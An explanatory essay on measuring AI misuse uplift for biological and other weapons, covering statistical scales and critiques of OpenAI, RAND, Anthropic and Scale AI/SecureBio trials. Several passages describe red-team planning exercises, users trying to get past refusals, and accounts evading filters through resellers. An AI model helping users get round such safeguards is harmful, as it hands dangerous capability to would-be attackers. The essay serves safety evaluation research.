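# AI misuse uplift as a property of a user and a model together

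## What misuse uplift is and whose uplift is measured

Misuse uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an artificial intelligence (AI) model, beyond what other tools already give. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can answer questions, write code and carry out multi-step tasks. In 2023, a White House executive order called for evaluations of whether AI could lower the barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to track how much their own models would help a person do such harm.

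Uplift is the change from a baseline, which is what people achieve with other tools but without the model. An early classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that chatbots could give students information about potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exercise had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how much of this the students would have found with a search engine.

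Researchers disagree, often without saying so, about whether uplift belongs to a model alone or to a model and its user together. Chan and colleagues define capability uplift as the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise, although they also argue that it varies across users. Gupta and colleagues include the user in their definition, which is the increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack, relative to public tools alone. Under the first definition it makes sense to ask how much uplift a model has, but under the second we must also say who is using it.

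### Two outcomes for each user

Statisticians have a standard notation for what a treatment does to the people who receive it, which Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923 and Donald Rubin later popularized. It carries over directly. Take a task and a user u. Let Y1(u) be the result that u would get with the model and Y0(u) the result that u would get without it, everything else being equal. The result can be a score, or simply 1 for success and 0 for failure. The effect of the model on this one user is

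Y1(u) − Y0(u).

The effect can be positive, zero or negative. (The word "uplift" suggests only the first, and some methodologists avoid it for that reason.)

No one can observe this quantity for a single person, because somebody who did the task with the model did not, on that occasion, also do it without. Asking the same person to do the task twice does not help much, because people know more the second time. Gupta and colleagues tested a pre-release model with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for hypothetical attacks. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which writers had used the model. Some participants wrote a plan with only the internet on the first day and revised it with the model on the second, while others had the model from the start. For at least one type of weapon, comparing each person with their earlier self and comparing separate groups showed statistically significant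 changes in opposite directions. The second-day result differs from Y1(u) because it measures a person who has both the model and a day's work behind them. The study also had no group that revised its plans without the model, so part of any second-day gain may come from the chance to revise.

Researchers can estimate the average uplift for a group because the average of everybody's Y1(u) − Y0(u) equals the average of Y1(u) minus the average of Y0(u), and those two averages can come from different people. Suppose a researcher runs a randomized controlled trial, tossing a coin for each of 2,000 students and giving the model to those who get heads. The two halves will closely resemble each other in skill, patience, prior knowledge and other traits, including those nobody recorded. The average score of the half without the model is therefore a fair estimate of what the other half would have scored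 without it.

The researcher can do the same sum for only those users who share some characteristic, such as a doctorate in biology. The result is the conditional average effect for that group, here τ(g):

τ(g) = average of Y1(u) − Y0(u) over the users u in group g.

The effect over a whole population P weights each group's effect by the group's share of the population, p(g):

τ(P) = p(1)·τ(1) + p(2)·τ(2) + … , with one term for each group.

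Average uplift hides how a model's effect varies between people, and some of that variation cannot be recovered from the trial results. If 20% of a group succeed without the model and 40% succeed with it, the model may have helped one person in five and harmed none. It may also have helped two in five and caused one in five to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. The trial results would be the same in either case. Splitting the group by skill or experience can reveal some of the variation, but only for traits the researchers recorded.

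In most trials, "with the model" means that participants had access to it, whether or not they used it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, separates the effect of access from the effect among people who used the model, and recommends reporting both. The difference between the two depends on whether participants choose to use the model.

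### What has to be fixed before uplift has a value

The relational claim is that uplift is a function of several inputs, of which the model is one:

uplift = f(model, user group, baseline, task, interface, time limit).

There is a single average effect to estimate only once all six are fixed, just as "the distance from Paris" has no value until you name the other place.

Uplift depends on the user group because each average is taken over some set of people. In *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, which compares the ways medicine reports treatment effects, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) write that an effect "naturally depends on the population considered". Uplift also depends on the baseline, through Y0, because people without the model always have something else to use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials for *RCTs for Frontier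 AI Governance*, and one made this point about programming. Before the AI assistant Copilot, programmers already had software that completed their lines, so a study of Copilot measures its advantage over that software. If search engines improve and the model stays the same, the model's uplift over search can fall.

The task matters too. Gupta and colleagues found that their model met their standard for material uplift in radiological scenarios but in none of the chemical, biological or nuclear ones. This result is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the task because the entry requirements also differed. Participants in the nuclear scenario needed no relevant coursework, while those in the others had to have passed at least one course.

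Vaccaro and colleagues list conditions that can raise uplift with a given model, including connected tools, more computation per answer, training in the model's use and practice over repeated sessions. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected a complete newcomer to AI to show little uplift at first, but thought the same person might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use AI tools.

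The relational claim, that uplift is a property of a user and a model together, is stronger than the claim that uplift is hard to measure. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers cannot recruit real attackers and study students or professionals instead, that providers change models in the middle of a study, and that people in the comparison group may secretly use AI. These difficulties could all exist even if each model had one true uplift, which better studies would gradually measure more accurately.

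The relational claim denies that idea. Even a study with a million participants drawn from the people who would really attempt the harm, a model that never changes and perfect compliance would not necessarily produce a single answer. It would measure the effect for each group very precisely, but if the model helps some groups more than others, the results would still differ, however precise they became. How much they differ is an empirical matter. If every group gained about the same under every reasonable baseline and interface, it would be harmless to speak of the model's uplift.

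### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

Whether uplift is "about the same" depends on the scale used to measure it, and several are in use. Suppose again that a group's success rate rises from 20% to 40%. The difference is 20 percentage points, and the ratio is 2. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67, so the odds ratio is about 2.7. If a model has no effect, the difference is 0 and both ratios are 1.

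Two groups can respond alike on one of these measures and differently on another. Colnet and colleagues give an example from trials of blood-pressure drugs. Without treatment, about 15 in 1,000 patients at mild risk would have a stroke within five years, compared with about 200 in 1,000 patients at moderate risk. The drugs multiply the risk by 0.6 in both groups, so the effect is identical on the ratio scale. On the difference scale, treatment lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points in the first group and by 8 in the second.

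If a model has an effect and two groups start from different baseline success rates, then the points it adds, the factor by which it multiplies success, or both must differ between the groups. Suppose that the model adds d points in both groups, whose baselines are a and b, and also multiplies success by the same factor r in both. Then d = (r − 1)a and d = (r − 1)b. Since a and b differ, r must be 1, which means the model has no effect. Anyone who reports a single uplift figure for all users therefore has to say on which scale it is supposed to be constant, and show that it is.

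*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the probability without it, and reports no strong correlation between this ratio and attackers' capability. This seems to count against the claim that uplift depends on the user as well as the model. But the figures come from risk models, not trials with people, so they are weak evidence about what attackers of different skill would do. Even if the ratio is constant, attackers with a higher success rate without AI gain more additional successes per hundred attempts.

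The measures also behave differently when researchers combine groups. The overall difference is an average of the group differences, weighted by each group's share of the people. The overall ratio is also an average, but it is weighted by each group's share of the successes that would have happened without the model, so a large group that would rarely succeed without it has little effect on the total. The overall odds ratio is not reliably an average of the group odds ratios. In an example constructed by Colnet and colleagues, the odds ratio is about 0.17 among women and about 0.17 among everyone else, but 0.26 in the two groups combined. The odds ratio has the advantage that counting failures instead of successes only inverts it, whereas the ordinary ratio can change drastically.

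### The harmful capability uplift ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio as the main measure for AI safety. They write

U = HAI/H,

where HAI is the performance of people working with the model and H is the performance of people with conventional tools only. They recommend a third condition in every study, in which the model does the task alone, with performance AI. This lets researchers calculate a synergy ratio,

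S = HAI/max(H, AI),

which exceeds 1 only if people with the model beat both people alone and the model alone. The two ratios can point in different directions. If the people in the earlier example rise from 20% to 40%, and the model by itself would succeed 50% of the time, then U is 2 and S is 0.8. The model doubled their success, and they would have done better still to hand it the whole task.

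U is easy to understand and has no units, so one can use it to compare a study of accuracy with a study of speed. Vaccaro and colleagues use it to compare published results, which range from 0.94 in a study by the research organization RAND to 2.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, their table lists 2.1 and 1.5 on a planning task and 1.32 on a different biological task, all from Anthropic's reports. One would expect this spread if the relational claim is true, but the reports do not give sample sizes, and chance could explain much of it.

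Values of U are not always comparable, because a ratio only makes sense if zero on the scale means none of the thing measured. If graders score plans from 0 to 10 and the average rises from 2 to 4, U is 2. If they had numbered the same eleven grades from 1 to 11, the average would have risen from 3 to 5, and U would be about 1.7. Success rates and completion counts do not have this problem.

Ratios have a different problem when the baseline is tiny. If success goes from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, U is 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. Among 1,000 users, this adds 0.4 successes on average. A rise from 20% to 40% has a U of only 2 but adds 200. No group with a baseline above 20% can reach a U of 5, because success cannot exceed 100%. A rule based only on large ratios would therefore miss skilled users, however dangerous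 the model made them.

Small baselines also make the ratio unstable. In a trial with 100 people in each half and true success rates of 1% without the model and 4% with it, the expected counts are one success and four, so U is 4. If two people happen to succeed without the model, U falls to 2, and if nobody does, U is infinite. Across these cases, the difference in success rates only varies between 2 and 4 percentage points.

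Vaccaro and colleagues treat the infinite case, where H is zero, as meaningful. They raise a "novel-capability flag" to signal that the model has made possible something the user could not do before and that the system deserves the highest level of scrutiny. This is sound for a task that is impossible without the model, but a trial seldom establishes that. If thirty unassisted people each have a 5% chance of success, all of them will fail about one time in five. The flag is also the same whether one assisted user in a thousand succeeds or nine in ten do.

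### One model, two populations

In an invented example, newcomers, trained people and specialists attempt the same harmful task under the same conditions, with and without the same model. Population A has 900 newcomers, 90 trained people and 10 specialists. Population B has 100 newcomers, 300 trained people and 600 specialists.

| | Success without model | Success with model | Difference (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio |
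|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 1% | 4% | 3 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Trained people | 20% | 40% | 20 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Specialists | 70% | 77% | 7 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Population A | 3.4% | 8.0% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Population B | 48.1% | 58.6% | 10.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The ratio shows newcomers gaining most and specialists least, while the difference shows trained people gaining most and newcomers least. Comparing failure rates gives a third result. The model cuts the specialists' failure rate from 30% to 23%, a fall of nearly a quarter, and the newcomers' from 99% to 96%, a fall of about 3%.

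The population figures follow from the group figures. In population A, 34 of 1,000 people would succeed without the model (9 newcomers, 18 trained people and 7 specialists). With it, the expected number is 79.7, a gain of 4.6 percentage points and a ratio of 2.3. In population B, the number rises from 481 to 586, a gain of 10.5 points and a ratio of 1.2. The model's uplift in B is therefore more than twice its uplift in A when measured as a difference, but about half when measured as a ratio. These differences come entirely from the mix of people, since the model and each group's response to it are the same in both populations.

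A researcher who tested the model on population A and published only the average would badly mislead anyone worried about population B. If the researcher also published each group's results, a reader could estimate the average for B by weighting the three differences by each group's share of B. Colnet and colleagues describe this procedure for applying a trial's result to a new population. It relies on each group gaining as much in the new population as in the trial, which is doubtful when students stand in for attackers.

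Chan and colleagues expect something like this pattern among real actors. They argue, without measuring it, that states and groups with similar resources may receive less relative uplift because they can already do so much. Even a modest improvement could still matter more in absolute terms once these actors combine it with specialist staff and advanced laboratories. Success rates leave out the severity of harm, and one success by a well-equipped group may do far more damage than one by a lone newcomer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes severity by defining uplift as a difference in expected harm, which depends on how many people try, how often they succeed, and how much damage each success would do.

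## Trials with students and doctorate-level biologists

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial that measured uplift separately for 50 biology experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4, its leading model at the time.

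Each person worked alone through five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. Its specialists, who did not know which participants had used the model, graded the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether the answer had all the key steps), completeness (whether it had the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it. Nobody did any laboratory work, so the marks measured only the quality of written answers.

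With the model, the experts' average accuracy was 0.88 points higher and the students' was 0.25 points higher. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for the experts and 0.41 points higher for the students. Neither group worked faster.

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. Five measures, five tasks and two groups allow 50 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level, two or three of those would be expected to look significant by chance. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which for all 50 would leave a threshold of 0.1% for each. With 25 people on each side of a comparison, only a very large effect could meet that threshold. OpenAI notes that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also argues that the usual statistical standards suit this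 subject badly, because they guard against false alarms when a missed danger could do far more harm. GPT-4 probably did help somewhat, at least among the experts, but the trial was too small to show how much.

### Why the two groups cannot be compared

The experts gained three and a half times as much accuracy as the students, but the difference may not be due to skill alone. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous biological questions directly, while the students had the standard version, which refuses some of them.

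Call the research version R and the standard version S, and write τ(experts, R) for the experts' average gain with the research version. The gap between the groups then splits into two parts:

τ(experts, R) − τ(students, S) = [τ(experts, R) − τ(students, R)] + [τ(students, R) − τ(students, S)].

The left-hand bracket compares experts with students using the same model, and the right-hand bracket compares the two models when used by the same students. Both contain τ(students, R), which OpenAI could not measure because no student had the research version. The gap of 0.63 points could therefore come from skill alone, the model alone, or any mixture of the two. Giving some students the research version would have separated the two effects, but OpenAI restricted that version to vetted experts for security reasons.

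About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and students spent some of their limited time trying to get past refusals. In a sample of conversations, the research version also wrote longer lists and cited sources more readily than the other version. The groups differed in ways unrelated to biology, too. Around half of the students used language models every day outside the trial, while very few of the experts did. The students were older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. OpenAI declines to draw conclusions from comparing the groups.

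### RAND's teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team exercise for RAND, in which researchers played the part of attackers. Twelve teams of three had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to plan one of four hypothetical attacks. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model, either "LLM A" or "LLM B", both from the summer of 2023.

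Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), each judging feasibility in their own field. RAND took the square root of the product of the two scores, so that good logistics could not make up for bad biology. One team with a model scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a combined score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

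Plans written with a model averaged 3.30 and plans written without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.64). The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. Such a wide range is expected when comparing eight teams with four. RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what these models could assist with. The low scores partly support this, since no plan reached the range that the scale calls satisfactory, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate gain. Walsh (2024) argued that neither the RAND report nor another recent experiment should count as conclusive.

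Refusals probably account for some of the null result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to check what it told them, and one team thought it might have slowed them down. RAND therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards in place. This result applies to people who cannot get around refusals, but it may greatly understate the uplift for people who can, or who have a model without safeguards.

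RAND also added three teams to one scenario to see what difference prior knowledge would make. Two "crimson" teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. A "black" team knew language models very well but lacked the other kinds of experience. The scores for that scenario were:

| Team | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed expertise | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
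| Crimson | no team | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Black | no team | no team | 5.24 |

Three teams used LLM B on the same scenario, and their scores ranged over four points. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up mattered more than whether it had a model.

This is not evidence that uplift depends on skill, because RAND had no crimson or black team without a model, and nobody knows what such teams would have scored with the internet alone. If the crimson team with LLM B would have scored 1 without it, the model helped slightly. If the team would have scored 3, the model lowered its score substantially. Skilled people can score higher than unskilled people both with and without a model and still gain the same amount from it.

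The black team had the highest score of all 15 teams, but RAND traced its success in biology mainly to diligent reading of academic papers and found that it had not relied on the model for its central tactics. Its uplift may therefore have been close to zero. Its score is also less reliable than the others because the team finished late and only four judges assessed its plan. The judges held their formal discussion without that plan, and the discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

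### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic removed the safeguards from its models before testing how much they helped people plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, the others also had Claude, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed marking scheme. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, found no comparable trial at six other developers as of July 2025. (It evidently did not count OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, by then an old model.)

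The control group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with the more capable Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives these results as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times, and lists 1.53 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The type of user stayed roughly the same across these trials while the model changed, which is nearly the reverse of the comparison that OpenAI's readers wanted to make. Uplift rose with the model's capability, as one would expect.

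The exact ratios are less certain. Anthropic reports the Opus 4 score as 63% ± 13%. Even if the control group's 25% is exactly right, the ratio over that range runs from 2.0 to 3.0, which includes the 2.8 that Anthropic had chosen as its threshold for stronger safeguards. The scores also measure progress towards a working plan, not success. Participants with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the control group on average, but every participant in the trial made critical errors.

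People usually call these novice trials. The label fits Anthropic's concern that a model could significantly help individuals or small groups with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. But Anthropic's results table does not give the participants' education, and the Future of Life Institute says only that they were recruited through SepalAI and Mercor, two firms that find people for work on AI. A reader would need to know more about the participants to apply the 2.53 to another group.

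Anthropic did not run the planning trial on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model when it wrote the *Risk Report*. It reserves these expensive trials for less capable models, where it still has to decide which level of safeguards to apply, because its strongest models get the stricter level anyway. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, but it leaves the least evidence on how much novices gain from the models that could help them most.

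### Anthropic's trials with experts

For a separate set of trials, Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorate-level training. One task, designed by Deloitte, was to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. According to a mid-2026 review of published trials, experts did 1.97 times as well with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model, the review reports average scores among 33 experts of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference of 27 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.7.

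The experts' protocols still contained serious mistakes. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports that participants in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures each and that none produced a complete protocol. Anthropic treated an average of 1.8 or more as ruling out the level of ability it was testing for. In a companion trial on catastrophic scenarios, no plan was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model.

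The summary gives averages of 5.6 critical failures for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists 5.6 for Opus 4.6. The *Risk Report* fills some other gaps in its Opus 4.6 column with results from Opus 4.5, so this 5.6 may be an unlabeled Opus 4.5 result. If the summary is right, experts made more critical errors with the newer model. Differences between small groups of participants could easily produce that result, and could also account for part of the improvement with Mythos Preview.

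Specialists who questioned Opus 4.6 for two days found it useful for summarizing literature and producing many ideas quickly, but it invented citations, agreed too readily and could not reliably tell a good idea from an implausible one. An expert can catch many of these mistakes, but it is less clear that a novice would.

The 2.53 from the planning trial and the 1.97 from the virology trial come from different models, tasks and marking schemes, so comparing them does not establish that novices gain more than experts. Using a ratio also disadvantages the experts, because their higher starting average limits them to a factor of 2.7, compared with 4 for people who start from 25%.

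### Experts first or novices first

Researchers and companies disagree about whether novices or trained biologists are the greater concern. Those more worried about novices point out that people without training in biology vastly outnumber trained biologists. If a model could raise novices to the level of experts, which is the danger Anthropic describes for known biological weapons, many more people could attempt an attack. Even if each had a very low chance of success, the total risk could be substantial.

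The argument for testing experts is that they start much closer to success. They ask more detailed questions, already know how to work in a laboratory and can notice when an answer is wrong. On this view, which the mid-2026 review supports, a model will give dangerous ability to trained people first, so large uplift among novices would be a late warning.

A simple model shows what the two sides are disagreeing about. Suppose that an attack succeeds only if the attacker has a sound plan, with probability q, and can then carry it out, with probability b. The chance of success is q × b. If a model improves planning from q to q′ and leaves practical skill unchanged, the gain is

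(q′ − q) × b.

In a hypothetical example, a model raises a novice's chance of producing a sound plan from 10% to 50%, and the novice has a 1% chance of carrying out such a plan. The model therefore adds 0.4 percentage points to the novice's chance of success. For an expert, the model raises the chance of a sound plan from 50% to 70%, and the expert has a 40% chance of carrying it out, so the model adds 8 points. The expert's chance of success rises 20 times as much, even though the novice's chance of a sound plan rose by twice as many points. Novices would still account for most of the additional successful attacks if more than 20 of them tried for every expert who did.

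The dispute therefore depends largely on two quantities that none of these trials measured. One is how far a lack of practical skill holds novices back. After its trial, OpenAI thought that access to a laboratory and expertise were more likely obstacles than information, because bioterrorism remained rare even though dangerous information was easier to find online than its researchers had expected. RAND makes a similar point from the historical record, in which 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon. Anthropic, by contrast, reports that experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge matters. If models can also coach people through laboratory work, b rises along with q and the experts' advantage shrinks.

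The other quantity is how many people in each group would try to make a weapon. Almost no novices want to. An uplift trial cannot measure this number, because its participants attempt the task at a researcher's request.

The trials give each side some support. In OpenAI's study, students with GPT-4 matched experts without it on two of the five tasks, which suggests that a model can sometimes substitute for training on written tasks. Later studies found that models helped novices a great deal on computer-based tests but did not clearly help them complete laboratory work, as the expert-first side would predict. The results with Mythos Preview show that doctorate-level biologists can also gain substantially. No published trial has given novices and experts the same unrestricted model and the same task, with an internet-only comparison for each group.

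Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that current models can already guide "motivated users" towards biological weapons. Their evidence consists of examples of what models can provide, with no comparison group, so it bears on capability more than on uplift. Their argument also depends partly on the users being motivated, and a person who keeps going for months is a different user from one who has five hours in a supervised room, whatever their training.

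Laboratory evidence would help most, because practical skill is where the two sides differ. The mid-2026 review found no laboratory trial that measured uplift among experts.

### Working scientists who used Claude

Evidence has also begun to appear from actual use rather than trials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists, or services that supplied them, used Claude for biological research that could also help someone make a weapon. Several cases involved state-supported research, and the users had disguised their location or bought access through resellers. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not assert that the scientists intended harm.

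Two of the cases suggest that the choice of model can matter a lot to a trained user. In one, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters limited this work to two of its weakest models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. In the other, a customer of a reseller used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The model supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan, and the work took about an hour.

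These are the company's own judgments about what its models contributed. Nobody knows what the scientists would have produced without Claude, and people who already work in virology laboratories could presumably have written a grant application themselves. The one-hour drafting time is more informative. If the same draft would have taken weeks without Claude, the uplift was large in time saved but perhaps small in what the scientist could eventually achieve.

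The cases do show that some of the people who use these models for sensitive work are trained scientists, but not what share. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search that starts from research institutions will find scientists and miss a novice working alone. Intent is also hard to establish. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (*The New York Times*), Volz reported that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

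The filters blocked only some of the requests in these cases. They stopped the ones that first drew attention to a proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. They let the Opus 5 grant application through, and work on venoms and toxins in the remaining two cases went ahead largely unhindered until Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic says this was by design. It had built the filters mainly to keep novices from recreating known weapons, because tests had indicated that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user. It no longer offers that assurance for its current models. It has restricted biological questions more broadly in recent models such as Claude Fable 5, and argues that the most advanced biological abilities should be available only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

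## The Scale AI and SecureBio study: novices who scored below the model alone

In February 2026, the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which compared people with and without models and also recorded how the models scored on their own. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some had only web search without AI summaries. Others could also use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and check one against another, as a real attacker might. They had up to an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

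Ten participants had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology, although two had some training in computing. They worked on the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could program in Python. They did the coding tasks, usually one each.

### Two ways of assigning people

The group of ten alternated between conditions, doing one task with the models and the next without them. Each person served as their own comparison, so a quick or diligent participant raised both averages. However, people remember what they learn. Someone who has just had a model explain cell culture for an hour is less of a novice when they go back to web search, which would make the models' effect look smaller than it is. The ten also covered 206 questions between them, so the study has a much better sample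 of questions than of people.

Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each of the 47 programmers to one condition, as in an ordinary randomized controlled trial. This avoids the problem of memory, but only about 15 people did each coding task, so one or two unusually able participants can shift the average a lot.

Neither design can show whether scientific training changes uplift. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, the two groups did different tasks, so a difference between them could come from the people or from the tasks. OpenAI's study has a similar problem, because its experts and students had different training and also used different versions of GPT-4.

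### What the odds ratio of 4.16 means

After statistical adjustment, the models raised novices' accuracy across all tasks from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues' abstract describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer, and accuracy itself rose less than fourfold.

At an accuracy of 5%, the odds are about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. This is 3.6 times the original 5%. In general, if p is the accuracy without the model and OR is the odds ratio, accuracy rises by a factor of

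OR/(1 − p + p·OR).

If the 5% is exact, the interval for this factor is about 2.4 to 5.3. If novices had started at 50%, the same odds ratio of 4.16 would have raised their accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

Medical researchers know this problem well. In *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) describe a drug that raises survival from 70% to 85%. The odds ratio is 2.4, but patients are only 1.2 times as likely to survive. The two measures are close when the outcome is rare, roughly below 10%, so the error in the Scale AI and SecureBio study is modest, but it is still easily repeated. A University of Virginia commentary, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), gives the result as "roughly 4x more accurate". The effect is large on any scale, and the simplest way to report it is as a rise from 5% to over 17%.

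### Novices, experts and models alone

Novices using the models beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology experiments, novices scored 5.1% with web search and 27.7% with the models, while experts with web search scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices' scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology, with 32.5% against the assisted novices' 25.3%.

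These scores look low partly because the marking was all or nothing. Each question had 4 to 10 statements, and a participant had to select every true one and no false ones. Someone with an independent 80% chance of judging each statement correctly would get a six-statement question right only 26% of the time.

The conditions of the comparison with experts favored the novices, who had several models and up to 90 minutes for each question. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes and could not use a model. With these advantages, novices can match or beat experts who have a search engine, at least on some tests. Experts with the same models and the same time might have gained as much or more, so the result does not show that models close the gap between novices and experts.

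The models generally scored higher on their own than the novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, a standalone model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the assisted novices' score, for a synergy ratio of about 0.5. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the model scored 60.5% and the assisted novices 42.2%. On the pathogen test, the average model scored 41.1%, almost exactly the same as the assisted novices. Zhang and colleagues often compare the novices with the best single model, which is a demanding standard because participants could not know in advance which model would do best.

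Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, gave the opposite result. Assisted novices scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best standalone model and 10.7% for the average model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. The evidence is thin. The study used only 18 questions from the exam, with one participant listed for each, so 27.8% probably means five right answers, and the best model's score is equivalent to about four. The researchers also stopped using the exam early because a few participants had found questions from it in full on the web.

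### Why a pair can score below its model

Anyone with a model can copy its answers, so it may seem odd that people did worse than the models they were using. Suppose that the model gives the user a right answer with probability a, and that the user then keeps it with probability k. When the model is wrong, the user finds the right answer anyway with probability r. The pair's accuracy is

a·k + (1 − a)·r.

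A user who asks poorly lowers a, one who distrusts right answers lowers k, and one who accepts wrong answers lowers r.

This example assumes that r is 5% on the molecular biology test. If novices got right answers from the models at the rate seen in the standalone test (49.2%), they must have discarded more than half of them to score 25.3%. If they kept every right answer, the models must have given them one on only 21% of questions. The published scores fit either explanation, or a mixture of the two.

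Participants' notes suggest that they scored lower partly because of how they prompted the models. One complained that a model had looked for the best answer instead of every possible answer. Such a response loses the mark on a test that requires every true statement, even if the model could have identified them all. The standalone tests avoided this by asking the models to identify all the correct statements.

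Zhang and colleagues also report some evidence about trust. Of the participants with models, 80.5% asked them outright for answers, 83.1% tried to verify what the models told them, and 51.9% were unsure which model to believe when comparing them. Verification is of limited use to people who would get 5% of the questions right by themselves. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that on these tests novices lost more by overruling right answers than by accepting wrong ones. This is only a correlation, though, and people may have deferred more on questions the models were more likely to get right.

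These percentages probably count each person's work on each set of tasks separately, so some people would be counted several times. They cannot be shares of participants, although the paper presents them that way, because no group of 57 or fewer people could produce both 80.5% and 83.1% along with the study's other figures. A total of 77 fits them all.

Using the models also made people more confident, which was somewhat justified. When participants were completely sure of an answer, they were correct about 45% of the time with the models and about 35% without, so they were overconfident either way.

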